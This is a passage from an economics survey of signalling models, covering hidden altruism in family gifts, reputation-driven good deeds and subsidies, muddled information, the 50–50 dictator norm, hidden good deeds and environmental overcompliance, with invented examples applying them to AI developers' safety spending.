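Later survey data fit this picture reasonably well. *Unequal Bequests* (2015) found that one-third of American parents with wills planned to divide their estates unequally, which it described as more than most people realised. This still leaves about two-thirds planning to divide equally. The unequal plans were concentrated in families with stepchildren, or with genetic children whom the parent had never had contact with. Everyone in such families can already see that the ties differ, so an equal will would do little to hide the difference.

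### Caring about someone who cares back

The central result on gifts and hidden altruism comes from *Private Information of Nonpaternalistic Altruism* (Fong, 2009), a study of people who exchange gifts without knowing how altruistic the other is. A non-paternalistic altruist cares about another person's overall welfare, including whatever that person cares about. A paternalistic altruist cares about something narrower, such as how much the other person eats or whether they go to church. If a mother loves her son and his altruism toward her is non-paternalistic, he cares about how she feels about his life.

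In an ordinary signalling game, the receiver's belief matters to the sender because the receiver acts on it, as when Spence's employer pays a higher wage. A mother who receives money from her son may do nothing in response, but she is happier if she believes certain things about him, and he values her happiness. Her belief therefore enters his payoff directly. In 1989, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti had developed a theory of such situations, called psychological games, in which payoffs depend on people's beliefs as well as their actions. Fong used their techniques and found that gift giving under hidden altruism can nevertheless be analysed as a conventional signalling game.

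Fong then applied standard refinements and reached two conclusions, which hold only for some ranges of parameter values. People tend to give more than they would under full information. They also exaggerate more when the recipient is more altruistic, even though they have no intrinsic concern for fairness or for returning favours.

The second conclusion offers a new explanation of reciprocity. In Fong's model, the giver's altruism is unconditional, but the gain from seeming altruistic depends on the recipient, so giving more to kind people can look like a reward for kindness. If a generous gift reveals that its giver is altruistic, the recipient has more reason to exaggerate their own altruism in return.

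Hidden social preferences are not always revealed this way. According to Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, Fong's model has two periods in which players move in turn, and no pooling equilibrium survives. Their own model is a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which one player's dislike of unequal outcomes is hidden, and only a pooling equilibrium exists. If that player does not care about fairness, they cooperate in the first round to pass for someone who does. In the second round they defect, while the other player cooperates again if they were optimistic enough at the outset. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. A fair player can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot stand out by doing something equivalent to giving a larger gift.

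### From a mother's belief to a larger gift

Genicot's *Two-sided Altruism and Signaling* sets out the algebra for a migrant son who sends money to his mother. The son has income y, sends t and consumes the rest. Write u_D for the utility that he, the donor, gets from his own consumption, and u_R for the utility that she, the recipient, gets from hers. Each person's welfare v is the utility of their own consumption plus a weight between 0 and 1 on the other's welfare:

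v_D = u_D(y − t) + α_D v_R and v_R = u_R(t) + α_R v_D.

His welfare includes hers and hers includes his, so the definitions are circular. The total effect is still finite, because each round of feedback is smaller than the last by a factor of α_Rα_D, which is less than one. With both weights at 0.5, one extra unit of his own utility raises his welfare by 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3.

When everything is in the open, the mother's love for her son makes no difference to the gift. It multiplies the whole of his payoff by the same number and leaves his choice alone. He sends the amount at which

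u′_D = α_D u′_R,

where the marks denote the utility of one more unit of consumption. Her weight α_R does not appear.

Now suppose that she knows his income but not how much he cares, and estimates his altruism at α̂. She works out his welfare from that estimate, and her own welfare becomes

v_R = (u_R + α_R u_D)/(1 − α_R α̂).

If the numerator is 6 and α_R is 0.5, raising the mother's estimate of her son's altruism from 0.25 to 0.5 raises her welfare from 6.86 to 8. She receives no more money, but she is happier because she believes that her son takes more pleasure in her being well. Because the son cares about her happiness, he wants to seem more caring than he is. In Genicot's model, mutual altruism alone therefore gives him a reason to care about his reputation, without the added assumption that he values esteem. Fong's problem becomes tractable for a similar reason. Once the circular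 definitions are solved, the mother's estimate occupies the same place in the son's payoff as the employer's wage does in Spence's model.

The son's payoff is now

v_D = u_D + α_D (u_R + α_R u_D)/(1 − α_R α̂).

The son's preferences satisfy single crossing. A larger gift leaves him less to consume, so if he finds it at least as good as a smaller one, it must make his mother better off than the smaller one would. A more altruistic son puts more weight on her gain and therefore strictly prefers the larger gift.

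The size of the gift follows from the same reasoning that gave the effort curve in the safety-spending example. Let t(α_D) be the gift that a son with altruism α_D sends when each level of altruism leads to a different gift. At a point where his mother's estimate is correct, sending one more unit lowers his payoff by

(u′_D − α_D u′_R)/(1 − α_Rα_D),

leaving aside any change in her estimate. One more unit of perceived altruism raises it by

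α_Rα_D(u_R + α_R u_D)/(1 − α_Rα_D)².

Since the extra money raises her estimate by 1/t′(α_D), the loss and the gain balance when

t′(α_D) = [α_Rα_D/(1 − α_Rα_D)] × (u_R + α_R u_D)/(u′_D − α_D u′_R).

The corresponding expression in the safety-spending example is k/(a − θ). In both expressions, the numerator is the value of reputation and the denominator measures how far the sender has gone beyond its preferred choice. If the value of reputation is positive, a rising curve requires u′_D to exceed α_D u′_R, so the son sends more than he would if his mother knew his altruism. Only the least altruistic son sends his preferred amount. The slope rises with α_R, so a more loving mother receives larger gifts from every type of son except the least altruistic, in agreement with Fong's second conclusion. If she did not love him, the slope would be zero and no son would have a reason to exaggerate his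 altruism.

### When it is better to seem less caring

For this result, Genicot requires utility levels to be positive, so that u_R + α_R u_D > 0. If this sum is negative, the mother's welfare is below zero, and a higher estimate of her son's altruism lowers it further, because she pictures him suffering on her account. A loving son in this position would like his mother to think he cares less than he does. Genicot opens her paper with lines by the psychiatrist R. D. Laing about Jack and Jill, who are each unhappy that the other is unhappy.

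Genicot's payoff also covers this case, though she does not pursue it. Single crossing still holds, so more altruistic sons still send more. But now the less altruistic son has to distinguish himself, by sending less.

An invented example shows how much depends on the condition. Utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, the mother has no other income and puts a weight of 0.5 on her son's welfare, and his altruism is either 0.25 or 0.5. The table gives the share of his income that he sends her in the least-cost separating equilibrium, first with his income counted as 100 units and then with the same income counted as 1.

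| | Altruism 0.25 | Altruism 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mother knows his altruism | 20% | 33% |
| Altruism hidden, income counted as 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Altruism hidden, income counted as 1 | 16% | 33% |

Changing the unit adds the same constant to both people's utility. Such a constant has no effect in most economic models or in the first row here, but with hidden altruism it determines whether gifts are too large or too small. The prediction of larger gifts therefore depends on welfare having a meaningful zero, a point below which sharing in somebody's life is a burden. That is not an absurd idea (people do hide their worry from sick relatives), but the zero is hard to measure, and people's choices under full information would not reveal it.

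### Hidden income

In the other half of Genicot's paper, the mother knows how much her son cares but not how much he earns. She is glad to think he is doing well, so he would like to seem rich. An extra unit of income always raises his utility, so he gains if she thinks his income is higher, whatever the level of welfare, and the problem of the zero does not arise.

Her example uses logarithmic utility and sets both altruism weights at 0.5. A son whose income is known sends one-third of it. If his income could be 1 or 1.5 and his mother could not see which, this rule would fail, because a poorer son would rather send 0.5 and pass for a richer one than send 0.33 and reveal his income. A richer son has to send about 0.59 to deter this imitation.

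With a continuum of incomes starting at 1, the gift schedule has the slope

t′(y) = α_Dα_R/[1 − α_D(y/t − 1)].

The poorest son sends a third of his income. As income rises, the share sent approaches α_D(1 + α_R)/(1 + α_D), which is one-half here. Solving the equation for a few incomes shows how quickly the share approaches this limit.

| Income | Gift if income is known | Gift if income is hidden | Share if hidden |
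|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 48% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 50% |

Near the bottom of the income range, a son who earns an extra 0.10 sends his mother an extra 0.13. His gift rises by more than his income because he has to set himself apart from sons who earn slightly less. At higher incomes, the gift rises more slowly with income. Genicot concludes that redistributing income among low earners would increase the total sent home. She also finds that when poorer migrants arrive, those who were previously the poorest send larger gifts, because they could now be mistaken for the newcomers.

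The evidence Genicot cites on hidden income points the other way. In field experiments by Jakiela and Ozier in 2012 and by Ambler in 2013, donors in a lottery gave less when recipients could not see the result. Genicot replies that people give under pressure from relatives as well as out of altruism, and that relatives can press harder when they know there is money. With De Weerdt and Mesnard, she had found that such pressure was probably one of the main motives for transfers within extended families in Tanzania. She suggests that a fair test of her model would have to control carefully for it.

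The reply is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute. If hiding income weakens pressure but strengthens signalling, gifts could rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, so either result would fit. A sharper test would use the model's other prediction that the recipient's altruism raises gifts when income is hidden but makes no difference when it is visible. Pressure alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Until somebody finds that pattern, the theory shows only that mutual affection can inflate gifts, and the experiments suggest that something else mattered more in the families studied.

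### Why generous people give their time

Gifts of money reach the recipient in full, but generosity often takes forms that waste part of its value, as when friends spend a Saturday carrying furniture instead of paying for a removal firm. Ellingsen and Johannesson ask why, using a model in which both altruists and egoists want to seem altruistic. Time is an inefficient gift because an hour of help is worth less to the recipient than the wage the donor could have earned. The crucial assumption is that altruists dislike spending time on others less than egoists do.

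In an invented example, recognition as an altruist is worth 10 to either type. Giving a unit of money costs an egoist 1 but an altruist 0.8, because the altruist values the recipient's benefit at 0.2. Giving a unit of help costs an egoist 1 but an altruist only 0.4, a figure that accounts for the recipient getting half as much benefit from help as from money. Deterring the egoist from imitating the altruist takes 10 units of either. This costs the altruist 8 if the gift is money and 4 if it is help. The recipient gets 10 from the money but only 5 from the help, so the altruist's saving comes partly at the recipient's expense.

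A field experiment by Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, which Ellingsen and Johannesson cite, fits the argument. Workers said they would rather have money from their employer, but they saw a non-monetary gift of the same value as a more credible sign of kind intentions and reciprocated it more strongly.

This explains what donors offer but not what recipients request. Someone who is moving house would prefer money and could ask for it. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain why they might not by assuming that people care more about impressing a generous person than a selfish one. Asking for money suggests selfishness, so it makes a friend less eager to impress the person asking. Genicot derives something close to this preference, since the son in her model gains more from seeming altruistic when his mother is more altruistic.

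The model also explains why people don't usually pay friends for such favours. Payment would make helping less of a sacrifice, so an altruistic friend would have to help even more to prove their altruism. An egoist is always sorry to be asked, because they must either refuse and lose esteem or help and gain none. An altruist is also sorry to be asked if the request is demanding enough.

A signal's usefulness to a sincere sender depends on how much more it would burden an insincere one. A developer might donate cash to an outside safety institute or assign its best engineers to safety work. If managers who care about harm mind assigning the engineers much less than indifferent managers do, they can show their concern with less sacrifice that way, even if the institute would have made better use of the money.

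### From a family to a company

Single crossing holds for safety effort as it does for gifts, because a concerned developer values preventing harm much as a loving son values what his money does for his mother. The exaggeration also has the same shape in both cases.

The reputational stake has a different source for an AI developer than for a donor. In the models of Fong and Genicot, the stake depends on the recipient's affection for the donor and is zero without it. Members of the public need not care whether an AI developer flourishes. They may be relieved to learn that it takes safety seriously, but because they expect less harm rather than because they share in its satisfaction. If k is above zero for a developer, it must be because people act on their opinion of it, such as by buying its products, joining its staff or regulating it lightly.

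This also changes who has a motive to pretend. The son in Genicot's model wants to seem loving only because he loves his mother. If α_D were zero, he would gain nothing from her good opinion and would not imitate anyone, so the model rules out a complete hypocrite. A company that is indifferent to harm still wants customers, so it still gains from seeming concerned. That gain does not shrink with its concern, and may even be larger if the company has little else to attract customers.

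Safety effort is also harder to observe than a gift. A mother knows exactly how much money she has received, and she both benefits from the gift and judges the giver. Safety effort may protect people who never hear of it, while the customers and officials who reward it see only part of what a developer does.

Gifts exchanged for material reasons are a closer parallel. *Who Should I Share Risk with?* (Wang, 2016) studied 26 villages in rural China, where households spend more than a tenth of their budgets on gifts and rely on friends for loans without collateral. In Wang's model, friends are safer borrowers, mainly because they would feel guilty about defaulting. Altruism makes giving less of a sacrifice for true friends, so gifts help people distinguish them from those who only want credit. The data support this to the extent that gift spending significantly raised the probability that households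 shared risk. The signal can work even if people don't value being loved for its own sake, because being seen as a true friend gives them access to help in a bad year.

Wang also finds that the poor have to spend more to prove their friendship. A poor impostor has more to gain from a loan than a rich one, so a poor friend must give more to be distinguished from an impostor. The same happens in the safety-spending example if the less concerned developer has more at stake. If k stays at 1 for the developer with concern 2 but is 2 for the developer with concern 1, which needs the reputation more, the effort required to deter imitation rises from 2.41 to 3. The more concerned developer would still make that effort, since it would go up to 3.41 to avoid being taken for the other type. But once the less concerned developer's stake exceeds about 2.91, it would copy even an effort of 3.41, and no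 level of spending can fully separate the two.

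## When observers cannot tell concern from a wish to look good, 1996 to 2019

Observers can allow for differences in the reputational stake if they know which stake goes with which level of concern, but they seldom do. One company may publish long test results because its managers fear an accident, and another because it is about to raise money. If both concern and the stake are hidden, observers have to infer them from a single signal.

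Charity raises the same problem. Glazer and Konrad (1996), in *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, proposed that people give to show that they are rich. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, cite their finding that typically fewer than 1 per cent of donations are anonymous, even though anonymous gifts earn the same tax deduction. Donors evidently like to be seen giving, but this doesn't reveal whether they want to look rich or kind. Bénabou and Tirole object that a wish to look rich cannot explain why people give blood or why they admire anonymous donors most. It also cannot explain volunteering, which would suggest that a person's time is worth little.

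### Three motives for a good deed

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people do good because they value the deed itself, because they want a material reward, or because they want others to think well of them. Someone who does an amount a of a good deed receives

(v_a + v_y y)a − C(a) + μ_a E(v_a | a) − μ_y E(v_y | a).

Here v_a is the value the person places on the deed for its own sake, y is the reward per unit, v_y is how much the person values money, and C(a) is the cost. The last two terms represent reputation. The person gains μ_a for each unit by which observers raise their estimate of v_a, and loses μ_y for each unit by which they raise their estimate of v_y, since that makes the person look greedier. The same equation can describe someone who wants to think well of himself, and who later remembers what he did but not why.

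People do more until the cost of doing a little extra equals the combined strength of the three motives. Observers can therefore infer that combined strength from how much people do, but not how much each motive contributes.

A subsidy for safety effort shows why this matters. Suppose a government pays developers y for each unit of effort in the safety-spending example. All developers have the same known reputational stake k, but they differ in concern θ and in how much they value money, m. If θ and m follow independent normal distributions, each developer chooses

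a = θ + ym + kρ, where ρ = Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + y²Var(m)).

The term ρ is how much observers raise their estimate of concern for each extra unit of effort. It is 1 when there is no subsidy. A subsidy makes developers' efforts differ partly because some want the money more, so observers infer less concern from extra effort and the reputational motive weakens. The table assumes a stake of 6, a variance of 1 for concern, and a mean of 1 and variance of 0.25 for the value of money.

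| Subsidy y | Credit per unit of effort ρ | Average effort due to subsidy | Effort due to reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 4.80 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3 | 1.85 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 5 | 0.83 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 6.60 |

A subsidy below about 0.76 per unit raises total effort slightly, to 6.17 at most. A subsidy between about 0.76 and 5.24 results in less effort than no subsidy at all. This happens only if developers care a lot about reputation. If k were below about 3.1, any increase in the subsidy would increase effort.

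Psychologists call the underlying effect overjustification, in which a reward gives people a second explanation for an act they would otherwise attribute to good motives. A reward can also change who takes part. In a 1973 study by Upton, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, offering money for blood attracted new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

If people also dislike seeming greedy, a small reward can do disproportionate harm. Once the reward is worth more than what people give up to take part, the deed is no longer a sacrifice and starts to look like a way to make money. In a laboratory, where subjects have nothing else to do, any payment is enough to cause this. Outside the laboratory, the payment has to exceed what people could have earned elsewhere, which may be a substantial sum.

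Bénabou and Tirole found support in an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson (2005), who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. The table gives the share who agreed.

| | No payment | Payment of about $7 | Payment they could pass to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The theory accounts for both rows if women care more than men about seeming compassionate. Women would then volunteer more often without payment and lose more when payment made their motives doubtful. The option of giving the money away would remove that doubt. But this difference between the sexes is an assumption, and if the groups were about equal in size, each percentage is based on only about forty people.

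Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested the role of reputation more directly by varying whether other people would learn what a subject had done. Subjects did a simple keyboard task to earn donations for a charity, and some also earned money for themselves. Payment was less effective at increasing effort in public than in private, as one would expect if being paid makes the work do less for a subject's reputation.

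### A private reputational stake

Observers can be unsure about motives even when nobody pays for good deeds. Suppose that in the safety-spending example without a subsidy, developers differ in both their stake k and their concern θ. Observers know the distributions of the two traits, which are normal and independent, but see only each developer's effort.

Suppose observers raise their estimate of concern by b for each extra unit of effort. As before, a developer stops where a − θ, the net cost of a little more effort, equals the reputational gain, which is now bk, so

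a = θ + bk.

Observers' estimates are correct on average only if b is the rate at which concern actually rises with effort across developers. For normal distributions, that rate is

b = Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + b²Var(k)).

The denominator is the total variance of effort, so b is also the share of that variance due to concern. b appears on both sides because the credit observers give for effort affects how much developers exaggerate. If observers gave full credit, developers with large stakes would exaggerate so much more than others that full credit would no longer be justified.

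If every developer had the same stake, Var(k) would be zero and b would be 1, so observers could subtract the exaggeration exactly, as in the basic model. With Var(θ) = 1 and Var(k) = 2, b falls to 0.59. If the average concern and the average stake are both 3, average effort is 4.77. A developer with a concern of 4 and an average stake makes an effort of 5.77, and so does a developer with an average concern and a stake of 4.7. Observers estimate the concern of both at 3.59, although it is 4 for the first developer and 3 for the second.

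The next table shows what happens when everyone's stake is multiplied by the same number, perhaps because the press takes more interest in AI safety. The last column gives the average exaggeration if observers could see each developer's stake.

| Stakes multiplied by | b | Average exaggeration | If stakes were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.51 | 6 |
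| 4 | 0.28 | 3.38 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 4.45 | 24 |

When stakes double, the share of variation in effort that concern explains falls from 59 to 42 per cent. Developers make only modestly more effort, because observers give them less credit for each unit of effort. Bénabou and Tirole derived the general pattern, in which the extra good behaviour produced by publicity grows only with the cube root of publicity once publicity is high. Eight times the publicity then produces twice the extra effort. Praise and shame therefore have diminishing returns even if publicity costs a sponsor almost nothing.

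Effort becomes less informative only because stakes differ between developers. If a new rule added 1 to every developer's stake, Var(k) and b would stay the same, average effort would rise by 0.59, and observers would learn as much as before. A larger audience probably multiplies stakes more than it adds a constant to them, since publicity matters most to companies that already depend on it.

### What higher stakes do to information

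*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) generalised this argument. It distinguishes an agent's natural action, which is what the agent would do if nobody drew conclusions from its behaviour, from its gaming ability, which determines how easily it can do more. In the safety-spending example, the natural action equals θ and k corresponds to gaming ability. A developer with a large stake responds to incentives just as one that finds exaggeration easy would. Single crossing fails because willingness to do more no longer depends on concern alone.

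Under their assumptions, higher stakes make actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. A new audience can therefore leave an existing one worse informed. Suppose only regulators see developers' safety effort, and then customers start to see it too, which doubles every stake. Customers learn something, but effort becomes a poorer guide to concern for regulators, with b falling from 0.59 to 0.42.

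A developer's concern and its wish to look concerned may also be correlated, as Frankel and Kartik allow in a 2020 presentation of related work. In the example, effort explains 59 per cent of the variation in concern when the two traits are independent. This rises to 80 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, because a developer that wants to look concerned probably is concerned, and falls to 35 per cent with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation would be negative if companies with little concern tended to need a good name most.

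*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that an observer can reduce the damage by committing to a rule in advance. Suppose a regulator wants to match its leniency to each developer's concern, and developers value leniency at k per unit. If the regulator always acts on its best estimate, it grants 0.59 units of leniency per unit of effort, and its average squared error is 0.41. If it instead announces a rate of 0.5 and keeps to it, developers exaggerate less, their effort tracks their concern more closely, and the error falls to 0.375.

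The rule is hard to keep to. Once developers had responded to a rate of 0.5, the regulator's best estimate of concern would rise by 0.67 per unit of effort, so it would be tempted to react more strongly than it had promised. Competing customers or investors could hardly resist, since anyone who deliberately underused the information would lose out to rivals who used it fully. An intermediary may help. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), the receiver sees only a score that an intermediary calculates from the sender's characteristics. A coarser score can lead to better predictions because the receiver cannot overreact to details it does not see.

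In Frankel and Kartik's main analysis, exaggeration has no value to anyone except the person exaggerating. But safety effort may prevent harm whatever its motive. In the example, cutting the rate from 0.59 to 0.5 lowers average effort from 4.77 to 4.5, so a regulator that cares mostly about harm might prefer to know less about developers' motives and get more effort.

### Norms that reveal little

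Many safety measures are all-or-nothing, so how taking part affects a participant's reputation depends on how many others do. Bénabou and Tirole describe this in terms of honour, which is how far observers rate participants above the average, and stigma, which is how far they rate non-participants below it.

In this example, an outside audit costs a developer 5. Each developer's concern, θ, lies between 0 and 1 with density 2θ, so higher levels are more common and the average is 2/3. A developer values the audit itself at θ, and every developer has a known reputational stake of 9.

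- If every developer submits to the audit, observers take any that refuses to have no concern at all. Refusal lowers perceived concern by 2/3, which costs 6, so even a developer with no concern submits.
- If no developer submits, observers would take one that did to have a concern of 1. That would raise perceived concern by 1/3, which is worth 3. Even the most concerned developer gains only 4 in total, so none submits.

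The same group of developers could thus all adopt audits or all go without them, and neither outcome would show which of them cared more. The cause is stigma: when few developers lack concern, the others want to avoid being mistaken for them, and the pressure to submit to an audit grows as more do so. If concern were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reputational gain from submitting would be 4.5 however many submitted. Only developers with a concern above 0.5 would then submit, so an audit would distinguish them from the rest.

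Refusing an audit carries less stigma if some developers cannot be audited for reasons that outsiders cannot check. Bénabou and Tirole show that such excuses make it less likely that more than one norm is possible.

Pooling can occur even when people can choose any amount. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Many people give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, attribute this to a taste for fairness combined with a wish to be perceived as fair. They point out two patterns that a taste for fairness alone would not explain: there is often a gap in the distribution of gifts just below half, and the frequency of equal splits depends on whether others can observe the choice and on the social distance between the two people.

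An invented example shows how this can produce a pool. Someone with £10 gives away £x and receives

−x − t(x − 5)²/10 + 6t̂,

where t is how much the giver cares about fairness and t̂ is the observer's estimate of it. Half of givers have t = 1 and half have t = 2. If nobody cared about appearances, the first group would give nothing and the second would give £2.50. With the wish to seem fair, both groups give exactly £5, and observers estimate t at 1.5.

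Giving £4.90 would save a giver almost 10p. But less fair-minded people would be slightly more willing to do it, and under D1 observers attribute an unexpected action to the type most willing to take it. They would therefore lower their estimate to 1, and the giver would lose 3 in reputation. This explains why there might be few gifts just below half.

Giving £5.10 would not help either. Past the halfway point the split becomes unfair to the giver, which bothers fair-minded people more, so under D1 observers attribute the extra 10p to the less fair-minded type as well. In the original safety-spending example, D1 breaks up pools because the more concerned type is always more willing to spend slightly more, whereas here the more fair-minded type is more willing to give slightly more only up to the norm of an equal split.

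Andreoni and Bernheim tested their account with dictator games in which chance sometimes set the gift and recipients could not tell when it had. As chance became more likely to impose a small gift, more dictators chose that gift themselves. Concern for the fairness of the outcome alone would not explain this change, but concern for image would, because recipients could more easily attribute a small gift to chance.

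Safety effort would produce this kind of pool only if concerned developers thought it wrong to exceed the norm as well as to fall short of it. Spending on tests doesn't meet this condition, because a concerned developer is glad to prevent more harm. The length of time a company keeps a security flaw secret while fixing it could meet it. If the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before there is a fix, and if it is too long, users don't know they are at risk. Companies with quite different levels of concern might then all settle on the customary period.

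### Hiding the good deed

If visible good deeds invite suspicion, a person might do better to hide them. Anonymous donations are rare, but *The signal-burying game can explain why we obscure positive traits and good deeds* (Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak, 2018) reports 17 of more than $10 million each in the United States in 2017. Some donors may only want to avoid further requests for money, but that would not explain why others think better of them for giving anonymously.

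In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a sender of high, medium or low type wants receivers to accept it as a partner. Weakly selective receivers want a high or medium partner, and strongly selective receivers want only a high one. Low types lack the means to send the signal. The others can send it openly, so that every receiver sees it, or bury it, so that receivers notice it only some of the time. Burying the signal requires nothing extra. Receivers who notice a buried signal also learn that the sender buried it, while those who miss it cannot tell the sender from one that sent nothing.

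High types can distinguish themselves by burying the signal if they care enough about the strongly selective receivers. In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations, the two kinds of receiver are equally common, sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff by 1, and receivers notice a buried signal a third of the time. A high type gains 12 from a strongly selective partner and 3 from a weakly selective one, while a medium type gains 4 from either. If strongly selective receivers accept only buried signals, the average payoffs are as follows.

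| Sender | Open signal | Buried signal |
|---|---|---|
| High type | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Medium type | 1.00 | 0.33 |

High types therefore bury the signal and medium types send it openly. With these payoffs, this is the only equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion. Simulated populations that learned by imitating successful members also settled on it, although they started with nobody sending signals or accepting partners.

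High types can also benefit from burying the signal if their good deeds are more likely than those of medium types to become known anyway. In either case, high types who can choose how deeply to bury the signal choose the most discoverable option that medium types would not copy.

Bénabou and Tirole treat visibility as outside people's control. If people can choose it, observers can learn something from that choice that they cannot learn from the size of a deed. In the safety-spending example with a private stake, greater effort suggests both more concern and a greater wish to look good. A developer that does the same work without announcing it gives up some public credit, but this matters less to a developer with little to gain from the public's good opinion. Someone who discovers the work can therefore infer that the developer's stake in that opinion is probably low, and attribute more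 of the effort to concern.

The inference has limits, because a developer that hid its safety work perfectly would look exactly like one that did none. Hiding the work can be a signal only if somebody sometimes finds out. Also, in Hoffman and colleagues' model, the sender that buries its signal still wants to impress someone. A company might keep quiet in public because it expects that the safety researchers it hopes to hire will hear about the work anyway. It would then still be seeking a reputation, but with a smaller audience.

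## Firms that do more than the law requires, and whether the excess is wasted, 1995 to 2026

Some firms make their factories or products cleaner and safer than the law requires, which economists call overcompliance. These firms usually want people to know about it. Overcompliance may reflect concern, but a firm that cares only about profit can also have good reasons to overcomply.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, describes two reasons economists had already studied for why firms exceed environmental standards. Customers may pay more for a clean firm's products, or the firm may hope to avoid stricter regulation. Neither reason explains every case. Customers seldom know how a factory operates, especially if it only supplies other manufacturers, and overcompliance is often followed by stricter rules, which some of the overcomplying firms campaigned for.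 Denicolò therefore develops a third explanation, which Arora and Gangopadhyay had suggested in 1995. By exceeding a standard, a firm may show lawmakers that the whole industry could meet a higher one.

### Overcompliance that invites regulation

In Denicolò's model, two firms make the same product, and both know whether the cost of using a clean technology is low or high. The government doesn't know, and it wants to require the technology only if the cost is low. In either case, one firm can use the technology more cheaply than its rival, perhaps because it developed the technology.

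The model has two periods. In the first, the law allows both technologies, and the government sees which one the efficient firm uses. The government then decides whether to require the clean technology in the second period. If it doesn't, both firms use the dirty technology, which is cheaper.

The table gives an invented example that follows Denicolò's assumptions about competition. The clean technology raises the efficient firm's cost per unit by either 5 or 15 per cent of the highest price any customer would pay, and the rival's by a further 25 per cent. Profits are per period, scaled so that each firm makes 100 when both use the dirty technology.

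| | Clean technology has a low cost | Clean technology has a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm's profit if it alone is clean | 81 | 49 |
| Efficient firm's profit if both must be clean | 144 | 121 |
| Rival's profit if both must be clean | 20 | 12 |

Regulation raises the efficient firm's costs but raises its rival's more, so the efficient firm takes much of the rival's business. It gains from regulation whether the technology's cost is low or high, so the government can't trust the firm's word alone that the cost is low.

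Adopting the technology early is more convincing, but it reduces the efficient firm's first-period profit. If the cost is low, the firm gives up 19 in the first period, and regulation would then raise its second-period profit by 44. Early adoption therefore pays when the second period counts for at least 0.43 times as much as the first. If the cost is high, the firm gives up 51 and would gain 21, so early adoption pays only when the second period counts for at least 2.43 times as much. The second period may be longer than the first, so the firm may give it more weight.

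Between those two values, the firm overcomplies only if the cost is low, and the government responds by regulating. Below 0.43, the firm never overcomplies. Denicolò also shows that overcompliance occurs only if the government would regulate knowing the cost was low, but would not regulate knowing it was high or without further evidence.

If the second period counts more than 2.43 times as much as the first, a firm facing a high cost would also like to overcomply. Suppose it counts three times as much and the government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cost is low. The government would regulate if it thought the chance was above 50 per cent. In the equilibrium that Denicolò considers most reasonable, the firm always overcomplies if the cost is low and does so a quarter of the time if it is high. Seeing overcompliance raises the government's estimate to exactly 50 per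 cent, and it then regulates 81 per cent of the time.

The government therefore imposes the rule in 16 per cent of all cases even though the high cost makes it undesirable, and fails to impose it in another 4 per cent even though it would have been worthwhile. Denicolò uses the term "over-overcompliance" for overcompliance when stricter regulation would do more harm than good. The term does not mean exceeding the future standard, which would be impossible in a model with only two technologies.

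An established firm might also use overcompliance to keep out a newcomer. In another version of Denicolò's model, the newcomer can recover the cost of entering the market only if the dirty technology remains legal, so the established firm may prefer a monopoly with higher costs to competition with lower ones. *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, notes that a firm with a cost advantage is more likely to gain from regulation if competition in its market is tough.

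Two cases illustrate the theory. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol, and it later asked California to base its 1996 standards on this fuel. Arco was the largest firm in the industry, and it supported the new rules although the industry association opposed them. Brown found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. The chemical company DuPont left an alliance of firms that made chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter controls on these gases. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the controls came in.

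Both firms did what the model predicts, but neither case shows that a regulator revised its view of costs because of the firm's actions. The cases also do not rule out concern, since managers who wanted less pollution might have taken the same steps. A firm's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of concern if the regulation would hurt its rivals more than the firm itself. An AI developer with a large testing department could likewise gain from compulsory tests that smaller developers would struggle to carry out.

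### Overcompliance that keeps regulation away

In the older theory of pre-emption, by contrast, firms would most like to avoid the stricter rule altogether. They clean up voluntarily to make it less likely or to obtain a milder one. Denicolò cites Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) as a prominent example of this theory.

An invented example shows how this can work even if nobody has private information. Pollution harms local residents by 20. A law would reduce the harm to 5 and cost the industry 10, but residents would have to spend 8 on a campaign to get it passed. The campaign is worthwhile because the law would save them 15. If the industry first reduces the harm to 12 at a cost of 4, the law would save residents only another 7, so they don't campaign. The industry saves 6, and residents are 1 better off than if they had campaigned.

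In this example, firms clean up more when residents can organise more easily. If a campaign cost only 3, the industry would have to reduce the harm to 8 to prevent it. An observer would be wrong to interpret the extra effort as greater concern. Denicolò notes that Lyon and Maxwell concluded from a pre-emption model in 2003 that voluntary action can also leave society worse off.

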